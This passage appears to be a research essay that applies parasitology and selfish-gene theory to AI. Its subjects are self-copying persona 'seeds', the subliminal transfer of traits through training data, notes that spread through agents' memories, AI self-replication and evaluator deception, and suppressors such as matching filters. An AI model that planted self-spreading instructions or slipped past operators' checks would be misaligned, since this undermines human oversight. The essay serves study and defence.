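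This is good evidence that the personas existed, but weak evidence about how common they were or what caused them. Lopez searched for accounts that fit the pattern, had no comparison group, and found few full transcripts. The users who posted most were the easiest to find, so her sequence may describe extreme cases better than ordinary ones.

A seed works like the copying note, except that a person copies it. In the comments on Lopez's post, one reader objected to calling this parasitism, because the users may simply want to help personas they believe are sentient. Lopez replied that a parasite is still a parasite when its host is willing. A text could also spread selfishly through people with good motives, if it made them want to help it but did nothing for the work they use the chatbot for.

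### What parasitology predicts

Douglas (2026), in *Persona Parasitology*, asks what would follow if these patterns really were parasites. He argues that the replicator is a pattern of information that can exist in both models and people, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona that seems or even is kind could therefore belong to a pattern that harms the people who spread it.

A parasite can gain by taking more from its host, provided the host lasts long enough to pass it on. Douglas concludes that each route favours a different level of harm:

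| Route | What the pattern needs | Harm to the user that Douglas expects |
|---|---|---|
| Long private relationship | The user keeps coming back | Low |
| Posts aimed at other people | The user stays well enough to post | Can be higher |
| Training data | Somebody uploads the text | Can be highest |
| Messages between AIs | No human involvement | No selection against it |

Suppose a mild version of a pattern leads a user to post twice a month for 20 months, and a demanding version leads a user to post ten times a month for three months. The mild version produces 40 posts and the demanding one 30. If users of the demanding version lasted five months, it would produce 50, more than the mild version. The same calculation applies to uploads for training data, which weakens Douglas's argument about them, because a user who stays well can keep uploading.

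A private relationship doesn't spread the pattern to new users. At most, the user copies the persona into each new chat, which is closer to vertical copying. This favours low harm, because the persona lasts only as long as the user wants it.

### Checking the predictions

Douglas's most testable prediction was that distinct strains would appear within about a year, differing in how they spread and whom they attracted. He wrote that if the phenomenon still looked as uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. He would also see individual personas spreading by many routes at once as evidence against the parasite view.

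The evidence so far leans against him. A TechRepublic article (August 2026) and *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, September 2026) still described a single phenomenon, with the same themes of the Spiral, consciousness, AI rights and a duty to spread the word. Lopez had also found pairs that combined several kinds of project from the start. But the two 2026 articles draw on the same news report, and nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of recent posts, so distinct strains could have gone unnoticed.

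Douglas also allowed that a small population might have too few generations to diverge. At two weeks per generation, a year would include only about 26. Uniformity therefore doesn't prove that selection was absent, but Douglas acknowledged that it would mean parasitology was not much use for forecasting.

His other predictions have done no better:

- **Lasting features.** He expected requests for continuity and AI rights to persist while decorative features such as spirals drifted. The spirals are still there, although he allowed that they might help the pattern spread.
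- **Evasion.** He expected subtler personas within months if companies suppressed the obvious ones. Lopez had already found two personas exchanging messages in base64, a code that most people can't read at sight, but there is no good evidence of an arms race since then.
- **Harm.** He expected more very mild cases and more severe ones, with fewer in between. This is hard to check because mild cases rarely attract attention.

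### One model's habit

A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o, then a popular ChatGPT model, tended to adopt this persona, and users who enjoyed it encouraged the model to continue. Other models could do the same because they were trained on similar text. On this view, the personas resemble one another mainly because similar models produced them, with little copying between users.

Lopez's own evidence supports much of this. The vast majority of her cases began with GPT-4o, and she thinks its March 27, 2025 update was probably the main cause of the surge. The major themes seemed to arise independently in most cases, and some users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts. According to TechRepublic, she induced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, before the surge. Kimi, the model that wrote the seeds for Papadopoulos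 and colleagues, produced themes of consciousness and persistence without any selection.

Cases also fell when GPT-4o became unavailable. Lopez noticed a decline after OpenAI withdrew the model on August 7, 2025, though the company restored it for paying users within days (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it daily (Small, 2026, *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*). TechRepublic reports that posts then dropped sharply, although about half of the accounts Lopez had originally recorded were still active.

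This decline doesn't show which explanation is right, because a parasite also declines when it loses its main host. The withdrawal was also incomplete, since some users tried to keep using GPT-4o through OpenAI's API.

Users copied personas from ChatGPT to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude, but it is unclear how much information each copy carried. Douglas suggests comparing the personas to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way. A prion passes on very little information because the other protein could already take that shape. Similarly, if a seed only triggers a character that the model can already play, differences between seeds won't be inherited and selection can't build on them.

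It also matters how many cases came from copying. Suppose that each case leads to an average of r others through its posts, with r below 1, while the rest start independently. Then

total cases = independent cases / (1 − r)

Of 10,000 cases, 8,000 would have started independently if r was 0.2, but only 1,000 if r was 0.9. Nobody has measured r. Brinsa reports that many of the accounts drew little or no engagement, which suggests that r was low, although people can use a seed without responding to the post.

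Researchers could estimate r from chat logs by checking whether new users had seen a seed before their persona appeared. To test for heredity, they could replace the spiral in a seed with a lighthouse, give both versions to the same models, and ask the resulting personas to write new seeds. If lighthouse seeds kept producing lighthouse seeds over many rounds, the seeds would be carrying information. If both versions led back to spirals, the models would be supplying the theme, which is copying bias. Comparing how often people repost seeds with and without a request to share would show whether the request gives a seed an advantage.

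For now, GPT-4o's habit seems the better explanation for how the phenomenon began, with copying probably adding a smaller number of cases.

### Traits hidden in numbers

Lopez found that many manifestos had an explicit aim of getting these ideas into the training data of future models. A model can learn an idea from text that states it openly, but it can also pick up a trait from unrelated data through subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the usual experiment:

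1. Researchers give a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You love owls."
2. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
3. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They train a "student" on the remaining answers. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never sees the instruction.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

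Researchers trained two student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that prefers cats. The student trained through a very restricted adapter, a small add-on that limits how the weights can change, named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for the student trained by adjusting all the weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that a preference transfers this way only with this type of adapter. Feng and colleagues found that adjusting all the weights can also transfer it, but needs far more data.

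The effect is fragile in other ways too. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% under an empty one, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that instructing the teacher produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and that transfer failed for a more complex idea, "AI is superior to humans".

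Transfer is strongest when teacher and student share a base model. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, cite a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that helps explain this. Here is the idea in a simple case. Suppose that one small step of gradient descent gave the teacher its trait by changing the weights by

Δ = −ε × gradient of the trait loss

The trait loss is lower when the trait is stronger, and ε is the step size. Let J be a table of how much each output on the number task changes per unit change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about JΔ. If the student starts from the base model and takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

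η × Jᵀ × JΔ

η is the student's step size, and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The effect on the trait loss is approximately

−(η/ε) × |JΔ|²

This can't be positive, so the student's step never weakens the trait, and strengthens it unless JΔ is zero. A student that started from different weights would have a different J, so the two parts would no longer form a square and the step could strengthen or weaken the trait.

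Hidden transfer can also occur through ordinary language. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, trained student models on paraphrases written by a teacher model with a strong preference for a particular animal. This raised the students' preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the paraphrased text expressed dislike of it. A filter that checks only the meaning of the text would not detect this transfer.

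### From output to training data and back

For a pattern to keep spreading this way, the student's output must help train another model. Vo and colleagues ran this loop ten times. They trained three teachers to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy of the base model on each teacher's filtered numbers, and then used each student as the next teacher. The original teachers mentioned owls in all their answers to questions about animals, the first generation of students in 55.6%, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The base model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers.

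The preference lasted but weakened. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because so much of their output passed the filter, so a typical chain might preserve the preference less well. Eight teachers that differed only in their random seeds lost between 3.5% and 98.5% of their answers to the filter. A trait that rarely showed in the text could therefore leave more training examples than one that often did, which might give it a copying advantage. However, the experiment didn't put competing traits in one population.

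Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran similar loops in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, using traits that were visible in the text. One was "bliss", a mystical style much like that of the spiral personas. One model trained on it wrote a document that it described as a seed, with a request that readers share it. When the researchers trained a fresh copy of the starting model in each cycle on documents written by the previous cycle's model, the trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs and held steady or faded in most of the others.

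Traits grew much more reliably when Roe and colleagues kept training the same model on pairs of answers, always marking its recent answer as better than the original model's. This procedure rewards anything that distinguishes the new model from the original, so the researchers gave the traits their advantage. Restarting from the original model in each cycle removed nearly all of the growth.

A rough formula shows what a pattern needs to grow. Let p be the share of a model's outputs that contain it. While p is small,

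next p ≈ m × a × r × p

- m is the share of the next model's training data that comes from this model.
- a is how many times as likely an output with the pattern is to enter that data as one without it.
- r is now how fully the next model reproduces the pattern's share of the data.

The pattern grows if m × a × r is above 1. In the later steps of Vo and colleagues' chains, each student mentioned owls about 93% as often as its predecessor. If r is 0.93 and all the training data comes from the previous model (m = 1), a has to exceed about 1.08. If only 5% does (m = 0.05), a has to exceed about 21. Users who post the same manifesto on many forums raise a, while developers who remove duplicates lower it. Developers also often train a new base model from fresh weights, which would probably stop most subliminal traits, but not ideas that the text states openly.

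OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a loop of this kind in the company's own training. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. The reward for that personality had favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins, and the habit had spread to answers given without the personality. Some of the model's outputs then went into training data for later models, and OpenAI found many more examples in that data.

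GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned these creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. The recycled text may have been enough to sustain the habit. But GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward could also have contributed. As with reward hacking, a habit that spreads because training rewards it isn't clear evidence of a selfish component. OpenAI could separate the two possible causes by training four versions of a model, one for each combination of including or omitting the reward and the recycled examples.

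No study appears to have shown a pattern completing the full loop and becoming more common because of its own copying advantage. For spiral personas, even one pass through the loop is unproven, because nobody has shown that a later model learned the character from the manifestos. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one with the manifestos and one without. Gemma's behaviour suggests that both might write about spirals, so the test would have to measure how much more often the model trained on the manifestos did so.

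## Whether human selection keeps selfish spread in check

Once people at OpenAI noticed the goblins, they could look for the cause and change how the company trained its next model. Developers can step in like this at many stages, and they decide which models to release or drop. The main objection to expecting selfish spread in AI is therefore that people breed AI systems much as farmers breed animals, so the traits that spread should be the ones people want.

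### The argument from domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, developed this objection in reply to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argued that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, which makes the danger "a question of degree" and no longer speculation. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, so he expects it to produce selfish AI systems too. Boudry and Friederich answer in four steps:

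1. Lewontin's conditions are a minimum, and populations that meet them can evolve in very different ways.
2. Selfish, domineering creatures come from blind selection, where nobody controls which individuals breed. Where breeders do control it, the result depends on what they want. Many dogs are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.
3. People control which AI systems get successors. GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.
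4. Developers, customers and regulators mostly want useful, safe systems, and will try to weed out any that seem selfish or deceitful.

The first step uses "Darwinian spaces", a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. It places populations along several scales, such as how exact the copying is and how much an individual's success depends on its own features rather than luck. Most computer viruses, for example, are a marginal case of Darwinian evolution because they multiply without mutating. Boudry and Friederich place AI far from the typical case too, because engineers make large planned changes, borrow ideas from rival products and, most importantly, choose what to keep.

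"Domesticated" here means only that people control how the systems reproduce. An army could breed lethal AI systems, just as people have bred fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

Hendrycks's strongest argument is that companies and governments that want to beat their rivals will adopt the most effective agents, even if those agents are deceptive. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can also reward safety. Airlines compete on their safety records, and security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. But they admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because it can fail in many more ways and its inner workings are largely opaque.

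### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, two biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control weakens. Tierra was a small ecosystem in this sense, and it soon produced parasites. The researchers consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, but they doubt that AI will stay in it.

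Their paper appeared in PNAS in April 2026, and Boudry published a commentary there in July. Boudry's longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), quotes and answers their objections. One objection is that breeding animals for fur or milk doesn't make them harder to control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which is what gives people their control. Boudry points to chess programs, which far outplay every human but are no harder to control than before. However, a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent can write files and run code.

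Another objection is that control is not centralised. Anyone can modify an open-weight model, and platforms may favour versions that hold users' attention or evade filters. Boudry replies that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of breeders, many of them selecting unconsciously, and that breeders' varied aims make it less likely that one selfish type will win everywhere. If somebody breeds an AI to be addictive, Boudry blames the breeder's motives, as with cigarettes. He also disputes that the Darwin Gödel Machine is close to an ecosystem, because its agents succeed or fail on coding tests that people chose.

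In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues stress that people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare failures. A fault that appears in one use out of 10,000 would escape 1,000 independent tests about 90% of the time. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), answers that breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. That is true, but he and Friederich had already noted that some bred potatoes turned out to be poisonous.

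Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by breaking into other computers. They accept that this copying is not yet evolution. But the experiments weaken the third step of the domestication argument, because control over copying now depends on containing agents that can copy themselves. Boudry himself finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, and supports banning the release of self-replicating agents.

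Boudry's description still seems right for today's leading models, since people decide which ones to train and release. In less clear cases, it is hard to distinguish breeding from an ecosystem. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for measurable thresholds for that distinction, and for regulators to assess the system of agents around a model as well as the model.

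### Whole systems and their parts

People can choose which systems to copy without controlling which parts get copied within them. Farmers have chosen which maize and rye to sow for thousands of years, but they didn't control which chromosomes ended up in the egg. Some maize still carries the driver *Ab10*, which lowers the number of seeds, and some rye carries parasitic B chromosomes.

A company may approve every model it uses while the agents running on those models write, retrieve and pass on notes that no person reads. The company then controls which models are copied, but not which notes. A press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be "absolute and complete". Even complete control over that reproduction would not stop a note from spreading among agents that are already running.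 Müller and colleagues also propose reviewing merged models and adapters, which would cover some of the components that could replicate.

Boudry argues that a deployed language model has no interests of its own, because its future copying doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. Genes have interests, in his sense, because their effects influence how many copies they leave. This argument applies better to models than to their parts. A memory entry can have interests in this sense even if the model that reads it does not, since how often the entry is copied may depend on whether agents follow it.

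Boudry and Friederich also say it would be pointless to describe a cocker spaniel's genes as manipulating breeders, because the fact that people like floppy ears already explains why those genes spread. They think talk of selfish replicators is useful mainly when no intentional agent is doing the selecting. No person selects which notes get copied if no person reads them, although an agent that weighs each note before copying it comes close to being an intentional selector.

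Finally, they count the sharing of features between lineages as a reason to think AI evolution is less Darwinian. This may be correct for whole systems, because sharing blurs the difference between lineages. But sharing also gives a selfish part a way to spread into new lineages, as outcrossing did for the yeast gene VDE.

### What people control in a model of self-designing AI

The mathematical model by Harris, in which people set each system's fitness (the computing power its successors get) but not its successors' design, makes this gap precise. Harris shows that a trait can grow in two ways: systems that have it pass it on, and systems that lack it produce successors that have it. In terms of averages, his equation becomes

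next x = [a × F × x + e × G × (1 − x)] / [F × x + G × (1 − x)]

- x is the share of systems with the trait.
- F is the average fitness of systems with the trait, and G that of the others.
- a is the fraction of carriers' successors that keep the trait.
- e is the fraction of the other systems' successors that acquire it.

People control F and G, but not a or e. If they allow carriers no successors, F is 0 and the equation reduces to next x = e. So if 5% of the other systems' successors acquire the trait, 5% of the next generation will have it even under the strictest selection.

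This isn't yet selfish spread. Harris's systems can't communicate or reuse parts of one another, so a system without the trait can acquire it only by designing it afresh, which is copying bias. But suppose that systems pick the trait up from carriers, so that e = βx. While the trait is rare,

next x ≈ (a × F/G + β) × x

If carriers always pass the trait on, a is 1 and the trait spreads when β is greater than 1 − F/G. This means carriers must add more new hosts each round than selection removes.

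### When choosing among whole systems is enough

Suppose an operator tests a large number of agents and keeps the top fifth. Their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a rare part lowers its host's score. The formula gives the number of new hosts the part needs in each round to keep its share:

| Cost to the host's score | Carriers that the operator keeps | New hosts needed per 100 carriers |
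|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 19.7% | 1.4 |
| 1 point | 17.3% | 13 |
| 5 points | 9.0% | 55 |
| 20 points | 0.2% | 99 |

Choosing among whole agents therefore works well against parts that do serious damage but poorly against those that do little. The LessWrong post *drift-diffusion threshold* similarly argues that, in networks, a "noise floor" limits how well selection on a whole can align its parts.

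Selection can also be too slow. Suppose the operator selects agents only once a month, while agents exchange files every day and every 100 carriers add five new ones a day. The number of carriers then multiplies by 1.05³⁰, or about 4.3, between selections. To keep the part from becoming more common, the test would have to make carriers less than a quarter as likely to survive as other agents, which even a 5-point disadvantage would not do.

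If every agent carries a selfish component, selecting among the agents cannot remove it. This can easily happen when all the agents read the same skill library or run on the same checkpoint. In Price's equation, the covariance between carrying the component and being selected is then zero, however harmful the component is. The operator would need to test some agents without it, and would think to do so only if they already suspected it.

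The test may also reward the wrong thing, and carriers can then do better than other agents. H59 earned almost the highest possible Worth under rules that EURISKO's designer had written, and the market that charged for tokens bred agents that got most answers wrong. Harris considers systems whose fitness is the sum of their real usefulness and their success at deceiving human evaluators, where the two vary independently. He assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a copy that then only copies itself. He proves that average usefulness and average deception both approach the highest values the systems can reach.

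For example, if the most useful honest system has a fitness of 1 and an equally useful deceptive one has 1.3, the deceptive line outgrows the honest one by a factor of about 14 in ten generations. Boudry and Friederich object that arguments about AI systems hiding their motives from breeders are circular, because they presuppose selfish systems. Harris's argument avoids this circularity, since a system only has to happen to impress its evaluators. But Harris keeps the selection criteria fixed, while Boudry points out that companies retrain models when they catch them deceiving people. The deception also spreads because it helps the whole system win resources, which makes it reward hacking rather than a selfish component. Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective tests, which would remove the reward for deceiving people but leave other forms of reward hacking.

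### Variation by design

Genetic mutations are random, but people and AI systems often change AI on purpose. Boudry and Friederich think this makes AI evolution less Darwinian, especially when designers replace large pieces at once. Deliberate change should also make selfish parts rarer, because a part needs many rounds of fairly exact copying to spread, and rebuilding a module from scratch ends that part's lineage. Müller and colleagues think directed change could instead make evolution much faster. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) explains their argument that a language model could predict what it needs to replicate and then find code that meets that need, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other lineages.

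Whether a selfish part survives depends a lot on how closely the designer inspects it. An engineer who rewrites a skill line by line will probably drop a pointless request to copy the skill, but an agent that copies a whole skill directory to get one script will keep the request.

Design can also produce replicators that chance rarely would. The seeds that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested seemed to spread only when they contained an explicit request to be passed on. Random changes to the letters of an ordinary note would almost never create such a request, but a language model could add one in a single revision, because "include this in future notes" is a natural thing to write in a set of instructions.

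## Suppressors in genomes and their counterparts in AI systems

Selecting among whole agents does little against a component that lowers its host's score by a fraction of a point. Natural selection among organisms is similarly weak against selfish genes that do only mild harm, yet most organisms work well. Biologists predict how animals forage or care for their young by assuming that each animal maximises its own reproductive success. Those predictions mostly hold despite selfish genes, and Scott and West (2019) set out to explain why in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*. Much of the explanation is that organisms have suppressors, which are genes or mechanisms that remove a selfish element's transmission advantage.

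### Why other genes gain from suppressing a driver

The biologist Egbert Leigh proposed that a "parliament of genes" keeps selfish genes in check. A selfish gene that harms the organism also harms nearly every other gene in it. There are so many other genes that one of them will probably mutate eventually in a way that suppresses the selfish gene, and the mutation spreads because its carriers leave more offspring.

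A gene's position determines whether it gains from suppression. Suppose a driver gets into 90% of a carrier's offspring and costs the carrier 10% of them. Each generation, the number of copies multiplies by

driver, and genes stuck beside it: 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.62

genes on other chromosomes: 2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.90

A gene on another chromosome still goes to half of the offspring, so drive harms it without benefiting it. If it mutates into a suppressor that makes transmission fair again but reduces the number of offspring by 1%, its figure rises from 0.90 to 0.99. The same mutation in a gene right beside the driver would lower that gene's figure from 1.62 to 0.99. Suppressors therefore tend to spread when they are unlinked to the driver, meaning inherited independently of it.

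Scott and West's model gives a simple condition for a rare suppressor to spread:

cost of suppression < cost of the selfish gene to its carriers

Weak selfish genes therefore escape suppression, but they may not stay weak. In one version of the model, a gene that gets into 55% of offspring reduces its carriers' fitness by 5%, while one that gets into 65% reduces it by 15%. A suppressor that reduces fitness by 10% can't spread against the first gene. But the second gene multiplies faster while rare, by a factor of 1.105 per generation compared with 1.045, so it replaces the first. The suppressor can then spread and eliminate the second gene. If the suppressor is always active, including in organisms without the selfish gene, the selfish gene may persist harmlessly instead.

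New selfish genes keep appearing, and each has some time to spread before a suppressor turns up. On average, for genes strong enough to provoke suppression,

distortion = strength of the selfish genes × (rate at which they appear / rate at which suppressors appear)

Genes on the X chromosome and in mitochondria, for example, make up about 4% of a woman's genes and would gain if women had more daughters than sons. If every gene is equally likely to mutate in a way that affects the sex ratio, the average distortion is 0.04/0.96, or about 4% of what these genes could cause unopposed. Genome size makes no difference, because a larger genome produces more selfish genes and more suppressors in the same proportion.

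The model covers genes that gain by changing a trait of the organism, such as its sex ratio. It leaves out drivers that simply disable rival sperm, but suppressors evolve against those too. Chang and colleagues crossed a strong form of the driver *Segregation Distorter* into 88 fruit-fly strains that carried its target. Without suppressors, males passed this driver to all their offspring. The share fell below 90% in 74 of the strains, though the paper's abstract gives the count as 52 of 90. Males with one particular suppressor averaged 225 offspring, compared with 104 for males without it, so the suppressor is a net benefit wherever the driver is present. But suppression isn't inevitable. *Ancient gene drives* discusses drivers that have held stable frequencies in wild populations for perhaps hundreds of thousands of years.

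The AI counterpart of an unlinked gene is an evaluator that a component can't influence. A model that cleans up its own memory file doesn't qualify, because it may follow an instruction in a note to keep that note. A separate program that only compares entries and counts results would be closer to a gene on another chromosome, as EURISKO's protected layer was.

The parliament of genes has no good counterpart in AI systems. Memory entries seldom affect whether other entries get copied, so they are unlikely to evolve into suppressors, and the operator has to supply suppressors instead. The balance that makes genome size irrelevant also disappears, because a larger store produces more spreading notes but is unlikely to produce more suppressors. Suppose a spreading note appears every 100 days and engineers take five days to deal with it. Agents then carry such a note 5% of the time. If the store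 grows tenfold and a note appears every ten days, the figure rises to 50% unless the engineers also get faster.

### Silencing transposons by matching their sequence

Animals silence transposons with piRNAs, short pieces of RNA about 23 to 29 letters long. Haase (2022), in *An introduction to PIWI-interacting RNAs (piRNAs)*, describes the main steps:

1. Certain regions of the genome, called piRNA clusters, contain fragments of many transposons. The cell copies these regions into long strands of RNA and cuts the strands into piRNAs.
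2. Each piRNA attaches to a protein of the PIWI family and serves as its guide.
3. When the pair meets RNA from an active transposon, the piRNA sticks to the matching sequence and the protein cuts the RNA.
4. The cut leaves a fragment that can become a new guide. The more active the transposon is, the more piRNAs the cell makes against it. Biologists call this the ping-pong cycle.
5. Some pairs enter the cell's nucleus and mark the transposon's DNA so that the cell stops reading it.

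Mothers also put piRNAs into their eggs, which starts the defence in the next generation. The P element can make flies sterile when only their father carried it, but not when their mother did, because her eggs already contain piRNAs that suppress it.

The usual explanation for how a genome first acquires piRNAs against a new transposon is the trap model. The transposon jumps until a copy lands in a piRNA cluster, and the cell then starts making matching piRNAs. If clusters make up 3% of the genome and jumps land at random, about one new copy in 33 lands in one. But each such insertion protects only one fly and the descendants that inherit it. The average must reach about four such insertions per fly before nearly all flies have at least one.

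Three experiments followed P-element invasions from an early stage. In *The Transposition Rate Has Little Influence on the Plateauing Level*, Kofler, Nolte and Schlötterer (2022) compared warm and cool conditions because the element jumps more often in the warm. In *Experimentally evolving Drosophila erecta populations*, Selvaraju, Wierzbicki and Kofler (2024) put the element into a species that had never had it. In *Rapid emergence of non-autonomous elements may stop P-element invasions*, Beaumont, Selvaraju and colleagues (2025) studied an invasion in *D. melanogaster*.

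| Species | Populations | Generation when the spread slowed or stopped | Copies per set of chromosomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D. simulans*, warm | 3 | about 20 | 13–17 |
| *D. simulans*, cool | 3 | 60–70 | 12–22 |
| *D. erecta* | 2 | 20–25 | 27 and 37 at generation 48 |
| *D. erecta* | 1 | never | 151 at generation 48 |
| *D. melanogaster* | 2 | 30–40 | 20–26 |
| *D. melanogaster* | 1 | 35–40 | about 7 |

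Slower jumping in the cool populations delayed the plateau but hardly changed its level, as the trap model predicts. However, Kofler and colleagues found fewer insertions in piRNA clusters than the simple model requires. The *D. erecta* population that never gained control did have insertions in clusters, and its ping-pong cycle worked against other transposons but never started against this one. By generation 62, too few females were emerging to sustain the population. Whether a defence starts in time therefore depends partly on chance.

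In the exceptional *D. melanogaster* population, the flies made hardly any piRNAs against the element. Defective copies missing their middle section had become dominant, and only 2% of copies were still full length, compared with 50% and 58% in the other two populations. Defective copies can't make the working enzyme that moves the element, and some probably make a faulty version that blocks it. Beaumont and colleagues conclude that the element probably stopped its own spread. Shortened copies of notes could have a similar effect if they lost the request to be copied but still filled the places where complete copies would go.

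Mammals have a second matching system, the KRAB zinc-finger proteins. Each has a row of "fingers", and each finger recognises about three letters of DNA, so a dozen can recognise a long sequence. According to *From Defenders to Hosts* (Bruno, 2026), the KRAB part of most of these proteins then attracts other proteins that pack the DNA tightly and inactivate it.

Transposons can escape a suppressor protein by losing the sequence it recognises. *Restricting retrotransposons* dates one such escape to about 12.5 million years ago, when a family of primate transposons appeared without the site that the protein ZNF93 binds. Some sites are harder to lose. Wolf, de Iaco and colleagues (2020) altered two sites where KRAB proteins bind in a mouse transposon, and found that the transposon needed both sites to copy itself efficiently (*KRAB-zinc finger protein gene expansion in response to active retrotransposons*).

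An AI system could keep a library of passages known to spread, compare every new memory entry with it, and keep matches out of agents' contexts. Someone would first have to find a sample of each passage, and new agents would need the library from the start, as eggs need piRNAs. The nearest evidence is from Papadopoulos and colleagues, who cut infection to nearly zero with a short warning. But a warning works through the agent's judgement, so their result is weak evidence of how well automatic matching would work.

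Exact matching would miss reworded copies, leaving them to spread after it removed the others. The mouse transposon suggests that a better target is the part a passage can't spread without. In the chain experiments, texts without a clear request to spread soon died out, so the request is a better target than the topic. But targeting requests also causes false alarms, because a software licence may legitimately ask people to copy its notice into every file.

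A suppressor could itself become selfish. Haase mentions a hypothesis that some piRNA-producing regions in mammals now persist selfishly, like the transposons they came from. The equivalent in agent memory would be a note with the instruction "delete any note that contains an instruction to copy it, except this one". Operators can avoid this by keeping defences outside the memory that agents write to.

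### Mistaken silencing and useful transposons

A silencing system can also damage the host's own genes. In *Adaptive evolution among cytoplasmic piRNA proteins leads to decreased genomic auto-immunity*, Wang, Barbash and Kelleher (2020) replaced three piRNA proteins in *D. melanogaster*, one at a time, with the versions from *D. simulans*. Two of the replacements interfered more with the flies' own genes and were slightly worse at making piRNAs. The results suggest that selection must balance protection from transposons against damage to useful genes. *Transposable elements in Drosophila* adds that silencing can spread from a transposon to the genes next to it.

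Suppressing a transposon's effects without stopping it from copying may help it spread. The human protein ZNF91 limits the influence of a group of transposons called SVAs on nearby genes in the developing brain, but it doesn't prevent them from making new copies. *Mini-heterochromatin domains constrain the cis-regulatory impact of SVA transposons* suggests that this may help SVAs spread, since each new copy does less harm. Telling agents to disregard a note while the software goes on copying it would have a similar effect. The note would harm the agents less, so selection among them would be even less likely to remove it. It's therefore better to stop the copying first.

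Genomes have also put transposons to use. Human immune cells build antibody genes by joining segments from a large collection, and different combinations produce antibodies that recognise different germs. Two proteins, RAG1 and RAG2, cut the DNA beside the segments. *Transposable element-derived sequences in vertebrate development* notes that this cutting resembles the first steps of cut-and-paste transposition. *Evolution of the RAG1-RAG2 locus* (Kapitonov and Koonin, 2015) traces both proteins to a single transposon that existed about 500 million years ago. *Functional regulation of an ancestral RAG transposon ProtoRAG* reports that a related transposon is still active in lancelets, which are small fish-like sea animals.

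Blumenstiel describes two other cases. In mammals, cells at the edge of the placenta fuse with the help of proteins that came from the outer coat of ancient viruses. In fruit flies, three kinds of transposon repeatedly jump to the ends of chromosomes, which keeps those ends from wearing away.

These cases took millions of years, so they are a poor reason to let useless notes multiply. They do support silencing components rather than deleting them where storage is cheap. An operator can disable a suspicious skill and keep one copy to review later.

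### Fair copying and shuffling

Normal meiosis is a defence because an allele that gets no more than its fair share can spread only by helping its carriers, or by chance. The equivalent rule for AI is that a component should not be able to change how many copies it gets by influencing the copying process. For example, the software could store each distinct note once, however often agents write it, and copy whole memories when it replaces an agent. Giving each training task the same total weight, or balancing the load among experts, follows the same principle.

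Such rules need a way to recognize the same component in different wording, since ten rewordings of a note would otherwise get ten places. They also take away the advantage of useful notes. That seems acceptable if agents can still find the single copy and the operator copies the agents that do well.

Recombination separates genes from their neighbours, which lets selection judge each one across many different genomes. An operator can get the same benefit by shuffling components among test agents. Suppose each test run gets a random half of the notes, and agents succeed in about 60% of runs. For any note, the difference in success between runs with it and runs without it has a standard error of about

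0.98 / √(number of runs)

With 2,400 runs, that is two percentage points. The operator can measure every note with the same runs, whereas testing notes one at a time would need a separate set for each. Shuffling also exposes hitchhikers, because a useless note no longer always appears beside a good one. But with 500 notes, about 25 will seem to have an effect by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so the operator needs to retest any that seem to have one.

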